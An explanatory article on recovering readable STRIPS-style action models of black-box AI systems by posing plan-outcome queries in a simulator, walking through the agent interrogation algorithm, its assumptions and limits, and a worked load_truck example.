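# Learning readable action models of AI systems by asking them questions

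## What an action model is and why one would ask for it

An action model describes what an AI system can do by listing, for each action, what must be true beforehand and what changes afterwards. Researchers in automated planning, the part of AI that finds sequences of actions to reach a goal, have worked with such models since about 1970. Usually a human expert writes the model and a planning program then uses it. In assessment, the system already exists, but the people who depend on it cannot read its software, so an outside assessor tries to recover the model by asking the system well-chosen questions.

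*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) gives the example of a customer who wants a robot to deliver her groceries but does not know whether it can do the job. She could ask a human courier whether he would pick up orders for several people, or whether refrigerated food can go in an ordinary bag. If he said yes to the second question in the middle of summer, she would start to worry. The robot's software offers her no similar help. She did not design it, may not have access to the code, and probably could not follow the code if she did. The robot may also no longer match its original specification, because it learns on the job. She could use a short account, in words she already knows, of what the robot can do and what happens when it does it.

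An action model describes the world in terms of objects, such as packages, trucks and locations, and predicates, which are yes-or-no properties of objects. For example, the predicate at(package, location) is true when the package is at the location. Applying a predicate to particular objects, such as package p1 and location l1, gives a proposition, a single statement that is either true or false. A state is a snapshot of the world that lists the true propositions, and any proposition not on the list counts as false. An action is something that the system can do with certain objects. Its preconditions are the propositions that must be true, or must be false, before the system can carry it out, and its effects are the propositions that it makes true or false.

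A black-box system is one whose behaviour the assessor can observe but whose internals she cannot read. A simulator is a program that imitates the system's surroundings, so that the system can try a series of actions and the assessor can look at the resulting state without a real truck having to move.

### One action, written out

The usual notation goes back to STRIPS, a problem-solving program for robots that had to rearrange objects and navigate. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes each action by its name and parameters, its preconditions and its effects. The effects are an add list of statements that become true and a delete list of statements that may no longer hold. Anything on neither list is assumed to stay the same. This convention avoids much of the work required by an earlier planner that treated planning as pure theorem-proving. That planner needed explicit axioms for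 the facts an action leaves unchanged (for instance, that objects stay put when the robot moves), and might have to prove those facts again after every move.

Nilsson and Fikes also separated the description of an action from the routine, the program that runs the robot's motors. The description covers the routine's effects but not how it produces them. This separation is essential for an assessor because with it she can hope to write a correct description of a routine she has never seen.

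Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, later set out the Planning Domain Definition Language, a common format that made it possible to run competitions between planning programs on shared benchmark problems. PDDL contains STRIPS and much else. Most planners, according to the guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, support only the STRIPS part or a small extension of it. Verma and colleagues keep to roughly that part too: a list of preconditions that must all hold, an add list and a delete list. In PDDL, the action of loading a package into a truck looks like this:

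```
(:action load_truck
  :parameters   (?package ?truck ?location)
  :precondition (and (at ?truck ?location)
                     (at ?package ?location))
  :effect       (and (in ?package ?truck)
                     (not (at ?package ?location))))
```

The words with question marks are parameters, slots for a particular package, truck and location. The robot can load the package into the truck if both are at the same place. Afterwards, the package is in the truck and no longer at that place. The effects do not include a change to the truck's position, so the truck stays where it was.

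A reader can already use this to make predictions. Suppose someone tells the robot to load package p1 into truck t1 at location l1 twice in a row. The first loading works but makes at(p1, l1) false, and the second needs it to be true. So the robot should execute one step and stop, with the truck at l1 and the package inside it. A plan-outcome query is a question of this form. It consists of a start state and a sequence of actions, and the answer is the number of steps the system could execute and the state it reached.

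In their slides for the 2021 AAAI conference, Verma and colleagues give two reasons for choosing STRIPS-like models. The models turn easily into ordinary sentences, as above, and they support counterfactual reasoning, so a user can work out what would have happened if the package had been somewhere else without running the robot again. However, in this basic form they can only describe worlds where an action always has the same result in the same state and the assessor can see the whole state.

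Another limit is that an action model describes what the robot can do and what would result, but not the robot's goals or preferences. In the grocery example, the customer can learn that the robot is able to put the milk in an ordinary bag and, if her vocabulary has a word for spoiled milk, whether the milk would end up spoiled. She can't learn from the model whether the robot would choose to do it.

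### Why guessing does not work

A customer who writes the model herself after watching a few deliveries may miss its errors, because a nearly right model can look right for a long time. *Learning by Experimentation* (Gil, 1994) describes a robot whose model for opening doors omits that the door must be unlocked. The model predicts correctly whenever the door happens to be unlocked, so the error shows only when the robot meets a locked door. A missing effect can stay hidden even longer. If the model for putting an object down omits that the robot no longer holds it, the action still goes as predicted, and the error shows only when a later plan relies on the robot still holding the object.

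Trying every possible model is not feasible either, because there are too many. For any one action, each proposition has one of three modes in the preconditions: positive (it must be true), negative (it must be false) or absent (it does not matter). It has the same three modes in the effects, where the action makes it true, makes it false or leaves it unchanged. That gives nine combinations, but two are redundant, which leaves seven. An action that requires the truck to be at the location and then makes this true behaves exactly like one that requires it and leaves it unchanged. The same goes for a proposition that is negative in both places.

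| Precondition | Effect: makes true | Effect: makes false | Effect: leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must be true | redundant | allowed | allowed |
| Must be false | allowed | redundant | allowed |
| Does not matter | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The choice for each proposition in each action is independent of all the others, so the sevens multiply. If load_truck involves only three facts (where the truck is, where the package is, and whether the package is in the truck), it has 7³ = 343 candidate descriptions, and a patient person could work through them. Two actions and five propositions give

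$$7^{2 \times 5} = 7^{10} = 282{,}475{,}249$$

candidates, about 280 million. Verma and Srivastava (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Models for Black-Box Agents*, put the figure for the same example at 9¹⁰, roughly 3.5 billion, because their count still included the redundant combinations. The difference hardly matters to anyone who has to search the list.

Realistic models are larger. An assessor writes a model with parameters, so she counts instantiated predicates, which are predicates with an action's parameters in their slots. The set of all of them is called P\*. The predicate at has two slots and load_truck has three parameters, so that predicate alone gives nine instantiated predicates, some of which make no sense, such as at(?truck, ?truck). For Logistics, the competition benchmark that load_truck comes from, Verma and colleagues list 18 instantiated predicates and 6 actions. The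 same formula then gives 7¹⁰⁸ candidates, a number with 92 digits.

The number of blanks to fill in is much smaller than the number of models. Two actions and five propositions give only 20 blanks, ten in the preconditions and ten in the effects. Verma and colleagues point out that a system that answers by running a simulator need not have any knowledge of its own preconditions and effects, so the assessor can't rely on asking about each blank directly, for example whether loading requires the truck to be there. But the system can try the action, and the assessor can work back from the outcomes to the blanks.

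Doing that without a strategy takes many queries. A crude but complete procedure would start the system in every possible state and try single actions from there. Verma and Srivastava estimated that this would take 85 × 2¹⁷ queries, about 11 million, for Satellite, a benchmark with 5 actions and 17 instantiated predicates. Their own method, which chooses each query based on what earlier answers have ruled out, used 127.

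### Three costs behind the word "data-efficient"

The drop from 11 million to 127 is in the number of queries, the figure that papers on this method usually report. "Data-efficient" can also refer to the number of steps the system executes. A third measure is the computation needed to find each query. A method that does well on one of these measures can do poorly on another.

The number of executed steps matters because a query may contain one action or fifty. The crude procedure asks only one-step questions. In the experiments of Verma and colleagues, the longest query plans had three steps, so their 68 queries for Logistics involved at most 204 steps. Neither figure includes the steps used to gather start states, which every query needs. The experimenters collected up to 60 of these for each benchmark beforehand by letting the system walk at random through the simulated environment. The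 extra steps matter little in a fast simulator, but with a physical robot every step takes time, and a random walk through a warehouse could break something.

Computation varies most of all. The agent interrogation algorithm, developed by Verma and colleagues, runs a planning program to find a question for which two candidate models predict different answers. The difficulty of that search depends on the benchmark, so similar numbers of queries can take very different amounts of time. Rovers took 370 queries at an average of about 5 milliseconds each, or about two seconds in total. Freecell, modelled on the card game, took 535 queries at an average of 2.24 seconds each, or about 20 minutes in total.

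The most important thing to minimize depends on the system. An assessor with a simulator on her own computer can easily run a million steps, so she will care more about the 20 minutes. If she has to set up each start state by hand in a real kitchen, she will let a computer run overnight to save ten questions.

### Where the idea comes from

Learning preconditions by experiment is older than the work on black-box systems. Carbonell and Gil's *Learning by Experimentation: The Operator Refinement Method* (1990) described a planner that generated experiments when an action's outcome differed from the model's prediction and several explanations fitted. Gil's program EXPO applied this method to models of a robot's world and of metalworking from which she had removed preconditions or effects, up to half of them in the robot's case. EXPO made the predictions much better but rarely recovered everything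 that was missing, and it needed a partial model to start from. The program ARMS, which Yang, Wu and Jiang presented in *Learning action models from plan examples using weighted MAX-SAT* (2007), instead infers a model from recorded plans, even when the recordings hold little more than the names of the actions and the objects involved. They offered the result as a draft for human editors, "not guaranteed to be completely correct". Verma and Srivastava then put questions to the system itself, starting with only the names and parameters of its actions and a set of predicates. By their own account, they were the first to generate questioning strategies for models of this kind. Their 2020 version assumed that the system had definitions of the user's predicates and always answered truthfully. The version of *Asking the Right Questions* that Verma and colleagues published in 2021 dropped the first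 assumption. The system only has to run a plan in a simulator, and a separate assessment program translates the outcome into the user's terms.

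## What must be in place before the first question

Before an assessor can question a system in this way, she needs a vocabulary, a list of the instructions the system accepts, and a simulator. The user supplies the vocabulary, and the developer usually supplies the other two. Verma and colleagues call these natural requirements, because developers already test AI systems in simulators and have to specify the instructions before anyone can use the system. This is reasonable for the instructions, but the vocabulary and the simulator can take a lot of work.

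### The vocabulary and the instructions

Each predicate in the vocabulary needs a test, a function that takes a state of the simulator and returns true or false. A simulator might store a truck's position as a pair of coordinates, so the test for at(truck, location) could check whether the truck is within ten metres of the loading bay. Somebody has to choose that distance, and the finished model will use it even if the user would not say that a truck nine metres away is at the bay. Verma and colleagues have the user supply these definitions, but someone who can't read the robot's software will probably need the assessor to write them. Extra predicates also make the assessment longer, since each one adds blanks to every action whose parameters fit it.

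The list of instructions needs only names and parameters, so it takes the developer almost no work, unless the system's only instructions are too basic to be worth describing. *Learning Interpretable Action Models of Simulated Agents Through Agent Interrogation* (Marpally, 2021) deals with this problem in small video games whose only controls are the arrow keys and a "use" key. The right arrow moves the player if the next square is free and does nothing if there is a wall, so a description of the key itself would be hard to read. Marpally recorded games, translated the state before and after each key press into the user's predicates, and made each distinct change a separate action. The lists became long because each action involved particular squares. In a snowman-building game, a board of 42 squares gave 74 actions.

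### The simulator

The assessor must be able to put the simulator into a state of her choice, for example with the truck at l1 and the package at l2, and run a series of instructions from there. An ordinary simulator only runs forward from wherever it starts. According to Marpally, the assessor also needs a supply of random starting states, a way to check that a state makes sense, and a world that changes only when the system acts and always responds to the same action in the same way.

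The check is there because many combinations of facts are impossible. In Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes blocks onto goal squares, a square can't be clear and also contain a wall, and a state without the player's position is meaningless. This makes it harder for the assessor to find out which facts an action depends on, because she can't always remove one fact, leave the rest alone and try the action again. If she removes "square 5 is clear" without putting anything in square 5, the simulator rejects the state, and she doesn't learn whether the player needs a clear square.

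The assessor may not notice when the simulator rejects a starting state, because Marpally's program returns the same result (zero steps, state unchanged) when the first action fails. To be sure that a fact is a precondition, she would have to check that the action fails in every valid state where the fact is false. Searching all the states takes a lot of computation, but Marpally warns that without this search the final model may contain spurious preconditions.

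### A question and its answer

In symbols, a plan-outcome query q and its answer θ look like this:

$$q = \langle s_I, \langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle \rangle, \qquad \theta = \langle \ell, s_F \rangle$$

Here s_I is the start state, a_1 to a_n are the actions of the plan, ℓ is the number of steps the system could execute, and s_F is the state it reached. If ℓ is smaller than n, the system could not execute step ℓ + 1 in state s_F.

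Suppose truck t1 and package p1 are both at l1, and the plan is to load the package, drive to l2 and unload it there:

$$\langle \text{load}(p1,t1,l1),\ \text{drive}(t1,l1,l2),\ \text{unload}(p1,t1,l2) \rangle$$

If everything works, the answer is ⟨3, {at(t1, l2), at(p1, l2)}⟩. If the robot can load the package but not drive, the answer is ⟨1, {at(t1, l1), in(p1, t1)}⟩. The assessor learns from the second answer that loading worked and that driving failed in this state, but not why driving failed. She learns nothing about unloading.

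The first answer does not include the intermediate states, so she can see that the package is no longer at l1 but can't tell from this answer alone which of the three actions removed it. Shorter plans leave fewer actions that could have caused a change.

The assessor also needs a rule for deciding whether a step has failed. For Sokoban and a second game, Doors, Marpally's program counts a step as a failure if the state is the same before and after it. This works for moves in a puzzle, but it would wrongly count a step as a failure when the instruction is supposed to change nothing, such as telling a robot to wait.

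### Running the plan or asking for a prediction

A system with a reliable model of its own surroundings could answer questions without an external simulator. Verma and colleagues suggest asking such a system what it thinks would happen if it carried out the plan. The same algorithm would then produce a model of the system's self-assessment instead of its behaviour.

The two models can differ. Suppose the robot's planning software treats every truck as able to drive, but a safety circuit stops any truck that carries a heavy package. If the package is heavy, a run in a simulator that includes the circuit ends after the loading step, but the robot predicts that all three steps will work. The run accurately shows what the robot would do, and the prediction accurately reflects what its planning software assumes. A customer who wants her groceries to arrive needs the model of behaviour. The self-assessment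 is still useful alongside it, because wherever the two disagree, the robot is likely to make plans it can't carry out.

A model learned in a simulator can only be as accurate as the simulator. If the programmers left out the safety circuit, the heavy package will arrive in every simulated test, even though it would stay on the loading dock in the real warehouse. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the simulator's design can affect their method, and they leave the problem to research on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check programs. Such a proof can show that the simulator matches its specification, but someone still has to check that the specification matches the warehouse.

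### How little the system has to do

The system itself only has to carry out the instructions it is given, without knowing the user's vocabulary or its own preconditions.

In their 2024 technical report *Learning Causally Accurate Models for Autonomous Assessment of Deterministic Black-Box Agents*, Verma and Srivastava also worked out how hard the questions are to answer. They treat the system as a database with a table of transitions, where each row holds a state, an action, the next state and whether the action succeeded. Answering a plan-outcome query then means looking up one row after another. They use three measures of difficulty from database theory, which differ in which part of the input is allowed to grow.

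| What grows | Complexity class | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| The table, for a fixed query (data complexity) | AC0 | With enough processors working in parallel, the number of rounds stays the same however large the table gets |
| The query, for a fixed table (expression complexity) | ALOGTIME | With parallel processors, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the query's length |
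| Both (combined complexity) | PTIME | The time grows no faster than a fixed power of the total size |

These are upper bounds. A more obvious way to write the query uses new variables for every step of the plan, but for such queries the known bound on the second and third measures is PSPACE, a class that probably includes much harder problems. Verma and Srivastava got the lower figures by reusing six variables, which is enough because each lookup uses only the previous result.

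The result makes the large assumption that the system has stored all its transitions in a table. With 20 propositions there are 2²⁰ states, about a million, and the table needs a row for each action in each state. Every further proposition doubles its size. Answering a query can therefore take an enormous amount of time relative to the number of propositions, even if the time is modest relative to the size of the table. A real robot has no such table and works out the next state by running its software, and the theorem puts no limit on how long that takes. The result still supports a more modest but useful claim, that a system able to carry out one step can answer a query by doing little more than carrying out the steps in order and counting them.

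### Reading predicates from an image

Some simulators return a picture instead of a list of facts, so the assessor needs a classifier, a program that determines from the picture which predicates are true. Verma and colleagues wrote classifiers by hand for Sokoban and for Doors, where the player collects keys to get through locked rooms. Both come from PDDLGym, a collection of simulated environments that includes the correct PDDL model for each, so they could check the result.

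In Marpally's description, the program first finds the outlines of the grid squares in the picture. It then compares the contents of each square with the known image of each object, by colour or by matching a template, and labels the square as clear, wall, block, player or goal. Finally it translates the labels into propositions, so that if the square cell_1_0 contains the player, at-player(cell_1_0) is true.

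The agent interrogation algorithm recovered the correct model in both games, after an average of 201 questions for Sokoban and 252 for Doors. However, the images were about as easy to recognize as images can be, since each type of object has its own picture and lines up with a grid. Marpally also built into the starting model the predicates that the benchmark includes only to help process and draw the images.

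The experiments assume that the classifiers never make a mistake. Marpally leaves noisy classifiers to future work, as do Verma and colleagues. A single wrong label could eliminate the correct model, because the algorithm discards a candidate model for good after one inconsistent answer. Even a classifier that labels 99.9% of squares correctly would get about ten wrong over 200 pictures of 50 squares each.

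### When the vocabulary is too coarse

Suppose the user has words for where trucks and packages are but none for fuel. Two states of the simulator can then have the same description and give different answers:

| | Full tank | Empty tank |
|---|---|---|
| Description in the user's words | at(t1, l1) | at(t1, l1) |
| Answer to drive(t1, l1, l2) | ⟨1, {at(t1, l2)}⟩ | ⟨0, {at(t1, l1)}⟩ |

An action model in this vocabulary allows only one result for each description, so it can't be right about both. Verma and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the user's vocabulary can express the system's model. They also note that the vocabulary limits the scope and accuracy of what the assessor can learn.

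The sign of trouble is two different answers to the same question, but the assessor can easily miss it. When she asks for a state with the truck at l1, the simulator has to choose a fuel level. If it always fills the tank, driving never fails during the assessment, and she ends up with a model in which trucks can drive forever. The program that Verma and colleagues used also stores every answer and reuses it when the question comes up again, which saves time but prevents a second, contradictory answer from appearing.

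An assessor who suspects a gap can switch off the store and repeat some questions from states reached in different ways. She can also try longer plans that return to the same place. If the tank holds enough fuel for four one-way trips, a plan to make six between l1 and l2 stops after the fourth. The truck is then back at l1, even though the first trip from there worked. The three-step plans in the experiments would have missed this.

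The algorithm has no such check of its own. It treats a failed action as a sign of an undiscovered precondition and searches for it among the user's predicates. If an action fails because a tank is empty, the algorithm could therefore add a mistaken requirement about packages to the model.

Once the assessor has found two conflicting states, the best remedy is to compare them in the simulator. If they differ only in the fuel level, she can ask whether the user would understand has_fuel(truck), then repeat the affected questions.

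Another way is to describe larger actions. In a game based on Zelda, the player must face a monster to kill it, but Marpally's vocabulary left out the direction the player is facing. Marpally's program modelled "kill the monster" as one action and searched for a series of key presses that achieved it, including a turn if necessary, so the vocabulary did not need to include the direction. This works when the system can always move between the states that the vocabulary does not distinguish. A player can always turn around, but a truck with an empty tank cannot refuel if there is no filling station. Marpally expects that in such cases the method could learn only an approximation.

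The assessor could also accept that driving sometimes fails and assign a probability to failure. But that probability would depend on how often the trucks in her tests happened to have fuel.

### Where the words can come from

Verma and Srivastava leave collecting concepts to separate research, such as work by Kim, Shah and Doshi-Velez (2015) and by Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) on acquiring concepts interactively from people. They add that training could instead teach users the concepts the assessor already has. *Bridging the Gap* (2020), by Sreedharan and colleagues, also starts from the user's own terms. It generates explanations for users who ask why a system did one thing and not another, and the researchers tested these explanations in user studies. They too say that the effort of collecting concepts needs further discussion.

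Recent work tries to get the predicates from vision-language models, which are AI models trained on both images and text. *ExoPredicator* (2025) gives such a model a recording from the environment and prompts it to propose a small set of essential predicates that might help with planning, excluding any that combine others with "and", "or" or "not". A separate step keeps the subset that lets a planning program find plans similar to successful demonstrations with the least computation. The experiments simplified perception, so the results give little evidence of how well the method works on real camera images.

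The selection step is the method's weak point for an assessor, because it favours predicates that are useful to a planner, even if no user would understand them. The assessor could use the method to list candidate predicates, but the user would still have to go through the list and reject the ones that mean nothing to her.

A vision-language model could also replace the hand-written classifiers. *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (2025) tested five ways of having such models turn images into PDDL, on tasks where several views each show only part of the scene. All five did better than planning directly from the images, but the paper lists insufficient recall as a remaining limitation, meaning that the models omit things they should include. These omissions are a problem here because any proposition missing from a state counts as false, so if the model overlooks a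 package, the assessor will record that the package has gone.

*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) combines predicate invention with large pre-trained models, and *STRIPS-WM* (2026) learns STRIPS-style models from images. *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (2026) is probably the closest to what the fuel example requires, since it invents predicates while refining a model.

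### Should developers have to support this?

Srivastava (2021), in *Unifying Principles and Metrics for Safe and Assistive AI*, argues that developers should build AI systems so that outsiders can assess them. Srivastava proposes that a system should make it easy for people to learn how to use it safely. Requiring only that a system be easy for its operators to use safely is too weak, Srivastava thinks, because a developer can meet that requirement by restricting who counts as an operator. After an accident, the developer can say that the person had not had enough training. Srivastava exempts products that hardly anyone needs to be taught to use, such as robot vacuum cleaners, from the stronger principle.

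Checking whether a system meets the stronger principle requires measuring how easy it is to learn, which tasks it can do and what safety guarantees it offers. For a fair comparison, the measurements have to work for any internal design, so Srivastava asks what is the smallest interface that would allow an independent evaluation. Srivastava suggests starting with the one described here, a simulator plus the ability to take instructions. A more capable system could also answer broader questions, such as under which conditions it could build a particular assembly. One such answer might replace many plan-outcome queries, but it would require much more of the system than running a plan.

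Srivastava expects the public to adopt systems more widely if they are easy to assess. This incentive may work for a company that sells household robots to cautious customers, but it gives developers who expect the assessment to go badly no reason to cooperate. Srivastava does not discuss what to do about such developers.

Even if the developer cooperates, there may be no faithful simulator. A kitchen with wet floors and children, for example, is harder to simulate than a warehouse grid. A simulator may also lack a way to set the state directly. If it can restart from a fixed point and always behaves the same way, the assessor can return to any state she has visited by replaying the actions that led there, though this takes extra steps. With a physical robot, she has to set up each starting state by hand and replace anything a query breaks, such as an egg.

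Assessing a system is harder when the developer is unwilling to help, because both the list of instructions and the simulator usually come from the developer. Without them, the assessor can only watch the system at work and learn from recordings. A developer who wants to look cooperative could also supply a simulator that leaves out the difficult cases. The assessor would then get consistent answers and a tidy model, and could find the problem only by testing the model's predictions on the real system.

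## Choosing the questions

Once the assessor has a vocabulary, a list of instructions and a simulator that she can set to a chosen state, she has to decide what to ask. The agent interrogation algorithm (AIA) of Verma and colleagues chooses each question for her based on the answers to the earlier ones. As before, actions have fixed results, and the assessor can see the whole state at the end of each query.

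### Filling in one blank at a time

An action model is like a form with many blanks. Each blank is a pal tuple, made up of a predicate, an action and a location, which is either the precondition or the effect. For example, one pal tuple for load_truck covers whether the truck has to be at a given place before the action. Filling the blank with a mode (positive, negative or absent) turns it into a palm tuple, where the "m" stands for mode. Verma and colleagues call a model abstract if at least one blank is empty.

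The assessor gives a blank the mode "absent" when she knows the fact does not matter to the action, and leaves it empty when she does not know yet.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the empty model, in which nothing is filled in.
2. Pick an empty blank.
3. Make three variants of the current model, one for each mode that could go in the blank.
4. Take two of the variants and find a distinguishing query, a start state and a plan for which they predict different answers.
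5. Put the query to the system.
6. If the system completes the plan, discard the variant that made the wrong prediction. If it does not, discard nothing and look for the missing precondition.
7. Do the same for the other pairs of variants, then go on to the next blank until none is left.

Step 6 needs an exact test of whether a variant's prediction was wrong. Suppose the plan has n steps. The system executes ℓ_A of them and reaches the state s_A, while variant i predicts ℓ_i steps and the state s_i. The variant agrees with the system if

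$$\ell_A = \ell_i = n \quad \text{and} \quad s_i \subseteq s_A.$$

A variant agrees with the system if both complete the plan and everything the variant predicts about the final state is right. For this comparison, a state lists its false facts as well as its true ones. The variant is unfinished, so it may predict less than the system's answer shows. For example, if no blank for the package's final position has been filled in, that position does not count against the variant. The algorithm discards a variant only if it disagrees with the system and the other variant agrees.

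### Why one discarded candidate takes many others with it

Suppose the assessor starts with the blank for the truck's position before loading, and an answer rules out "must be false". Any model built on that variant would contain the same mistake, so the algorithm never has to build those models. Filling in the next blank would have produced three models from that variant, and filling in the one after that would have produced nine.

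With three facts, load_truck has six blanks, three for preconditions and three for effects. There are 3⁶ = 729 ways to fill them in, including the redundant ones. Discarding one variant at the first blank removes 3⁵ = 243 of these, or a third. The share is the same for larger models, such as Logistics, which has 216 blanks.

Verma and colleagues arrange the abstract models in a lattice, a diagram with the empty model at the top and the complete models at the bottom. Each node stands for a set of filled blanks, and each step down fills one more. The lattice for load_truck has 2⁶ = 64 nodes, but the algorithm constructs only those on a single six-step path. It could not construct the full lattice for a larger model, because the lattice's size can be doubly exponential in the number of predicates and actions.

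But a mistake at the first blank removes just as many models, including the true one. Much of the algorithm is designed to prevent this.

An assessor who runs out of time halfway still has part of the model. At any point, she can estimate how much of it she has by counting the filled blanks, and she knows which blanks are still empty.

### Finding a question with a planning program

AIA uses an ordinary planning program to find a question, and the goal it sets is for two candidate models to disagree.

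Suppose candidate 1 requires both the truck and the package to be at the location before loading, and candidate 2 requires only the truck to be there. Both predict that the package ends up in the truck, and neither has anything filled in yet about the package leaving the location. The algorithm writes a planning problem with two copies of every fact, one for each candidate. At the start the copies are identical, because both candidates start from the same state. An action is available to the planner if at least one of the candidates allows it:

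$$\text{pre}(a) = \text{pre}_1(a) \lor \text{pre}_2(a)$$

What the action does depends on how many of them allow it:

| Candidates that allow the action | Result in the planning problem |
|---|---|
| Both | Each copy of the facts changes as its own candidate predicts |
| Only one | An extra fact, *disagree*, becomes true |
| Neither | The planner cannot use the action |

The planner reaches its goal when *disagree* is true or when some fact p is true in one copy and false in the other:

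$$G = \textit{disagree} \;\lor\; \exists p \,(p_1 \neq p_2)$$

In a start state with the truck at l1 and the package elsewhere, only candidate 2 allows loading, so *disagree* becomes true after one action and the planner returns the plan ⟨load⟩. This start state and plan form the distinguishing query. If the package is also at l1, both candidates allow loading and predict the same result, and loading again does not separate them either. The planner then reports that there is no plan, and the algorithm tries another start state.

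Two candidates can also disagree about an effect. If only one includes the package leaving l1 as an effect of loading, a single loading makes at(p1, l1) false in that candidate's copy and leaves it true in the other's.

The last action in the plan is always the one whose blank is being tested. The two candidates are identical except for that blank, so their predictions can't differ until the plan uses that action. Any earlier actions only bring the world into a state where the difference shows.

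All of this happens on the assessor's computer, and the robot does not move until the planner has found a query. Verma and colleagues used a standard planner called Fast Downward and got similar results with another, FF, so the method does not depend on a particular planner.

### Marking what is not yet known

The planning problem described so far can eliminate the correct model. Verma and Srivastava (2024) show this with a robot that can load and unload packages. The algorithm starts from the empty model and picks the blank for whether the package must be in the truck before unloading. Candidate 1 requires the package not to be in the truck, while candidate 2 correctly requires it to be there.

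Now suppose the query starts with the truck and the package both at the same place, and the plan is to load the package and then unload it. The robot has no difficulty with this and completes both steps. The candidates predict the following:

| | Load | Unload | Steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Puts the package in the truck | Takes it out again | 2 |
| Candidate 1: must not be in the truck | Has no known effect | Works, since the package is not in the truck | 2 |
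| Candidate 2: must be in the truck | Has no known effect | Fails, since the package is not in the truck | 1 |

Candidate 1 agrees with the robot and candidate 2 does not, so the algorithm would mistakenly discard candidate 2. This happens because both candidates leave the effects of loading blank, and the planning problem treats a blank as no effect.

The remedy is an auxiliary fact that means "it is not yet known whether the package is in the truck". In the paper's notation it has a subscript u, for unknown. The algorithm changes both candidates in two ways before it gives them to the planner:

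- An action with no known effect on the package being in the truck makes the auxiliary fact true.
- An action with no known precondition about the package being in the truck can only run when the auxiliary fact is true. If the precondition is known, or is the one under test, the action can run when either that precondition or the auxiliary fact is true.

The auxiliary fact is false at the start, because the assessor knows the start state. Loading has no known precondition about the truck's contents, so neither candidate allows it as a first step, and both now give the same answer to the query. (The report gives this answer as one completed step, although its table implies none, but their answers match either way.) The planner needs another query, such as starting with the package in the truck and unloading it. The robot can do this if the truck is at the right place. Candidate 2 predicts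 that it will work and candidate 1 that it won't, so the algorithm discards the wrong one. It then deletes the auxiliary fact, which never appears in the finished model.

The auxiliary fact also restricts the order of the questions. In the empty model no action has any known preconditions, so if the algorithm begins by testing an effect, every action requires an auxiliary fact that no action can make true, and the planner finds no query. The algorithm must therefore learn something about the preconditions before it can test an effect. Otherwise the order doesn't affect correctness, according to Verma and colleagues.

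### When the system stops partway

The algorithm does not discard any model when the robot fails to complete a plan. An abstract model usually lacks some preconditions, so it will often predict success where the robot fails, even if everything filled in so far is correct.

A wrong model can even make a correct prediction. For example, the robot can't unload a package from the truck if the truck is not at the place where the unloading is supposed to happen. Of the two unloading candidates, candidate 1 predicts this failure, but only because it wrongly requires that the package not be in the truck. Candidate 2 predicts success because it does not yet specify where the truck must be. Discarding candidate 2 for its wrong prediction would again eliminate the correct candidate.

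If the robot completes the plan, however, any candidate model that predicts failure is wrong. Completing the plan means that all the real preconditions held at every step. A correct but unfinished model has only some of those preconditions, so it must predict success too.

Successful queries can show that a fact doesn't matter, but not that it does. If loading works with the lights on and also with the lights off, the lights are irrelevant. If it works whenever the package is there, the package might be required or irrelevant, and the assessor has to remove it to find out. Loading then fails, which shows that the package is required. Identifying every real precondition therefore depends on the repair step, which the algorithm runs after a failure.

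Verma and colleagues start this step from the state in which the action failed. They search the known start states for one in which the action works and which contains all the same facts and some more. A working state rules out a mode for every fact, because the action can't require a fact to be true if it is false in that state, or to be false if it is true. The algorithm then adds the extra facts to the failed state one at a time and tries the action again.

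Suppose loading fails when only the truck is at l1, but works when the package is also there and is red. The assessor first adds the colour to the failing state, and loading still fails. She then adds the package's position, and loading works, so the package has to be at l1. When she removes the colour, loading still works, so the package doesn't have to be red.

Verma and colleagues print a different rule for this step. If the action fails after they add a fact, they fill in "must be false", and otherwise "does not matter". That is correct when they add facts to a state where the action already works. But in their example, the action works only after they add the package's position, so under this rule they would record that the position does not matter. An implementation needs one test for facts that are true in the working state and another for facts that are false in it. Their program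 reportedly found the correct model in all the benchmarks, so the mistake is probably in the description and not in the program.

The printed pseudocode has a similar problem. It runs the repair step only if the algorithm has discarded none of the three variants for the current blank. If one successful query has already ruled out "must be false", the repair step never runs for that blank, and "must be true" and "does not matter" both survive. The paper's text gives a better rule, which runs the repair step whenever the system can't complete a query.

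### A complete run for load_truck

Here is how the algorithm would learn load_truck with a vocabulary of three facts: the truck is at l1, the package is at l1, and the package is in the truck. The robot's true model is the load_truck action written out earlier, one of 343 candidates. The assessor has four known start states, which the algorithm tries in this order:

- A: the truck is at l1 and the package is elsewhere.
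- B: the package is at l1 and the truck is elsewhere.
- C: the truck and the package are both at l1.
- D: the truck is at l1 with the package in it.

The first blank is whether the truck must be at l1. The planner compares "must be true" with "must be false" and finds that they predict different results for loading in state A. The robot fails because the package isn't there. "Must be false" predicted this failure for the wrong reason, so the algorithm discards neither option and starts the repair step.

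State C contains everything in state A plus the package at l1, and loading works in C, so loading requires the package to be at l1. The algorithm adds this condition to the model and returns to the truck condition. State A can no longer distinguish the two variants because both now predict failure there, so the planner chooses state B. The robot fails again, and the repair step compares B with C. They differ only in the truck, so loading also requires the truck to be at l1.

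The algorithm needs no more queries after that, because it has stored the answer for state C and can use it for all the remaining blanks:

| Blank | Query | Predictions | Robot's answer | Discarded | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck at l1, precondition | Load in A | Must be true: 1 step. Must be false: 0 steps | 0 steps | Nothing | 343 |
| Package at l1, precondition (repair) | Load in C | None | 1 step; truck at l1, package in truck | Must be false; does not matter | 98 |
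| Truck at l1, precondition | Load in B | Must be true: 0 steps. Must be false: 1 step | 0 steps | Nothing | 98 |
| Truck at l1, precondition (repair) | C, stored | None | 1 step | Must be false; does not matter | 28 |
| Package in truck, precondition | C, stored | Must be true: 0 steps. Must be false: 1 step | 1 step | Must be true | 20 |
| Package in truck, effect | C, stored | Makes true: in truck. Makes false or leaves alone: not in truck | In truck | Makes false; leaves alone | 8 |
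| Package at l1, effect | C, stored | Makes false: gone. Leaves alone: still there | Gone | Leaves alone | 4 |
| Truck at l1, effect | C, stored | Makes false: gone. Leaves alone: still there | Still there | Makes false | 2 |

The last two rows compare only two variants, because "makes true" is redundant for a fact that must already be true.

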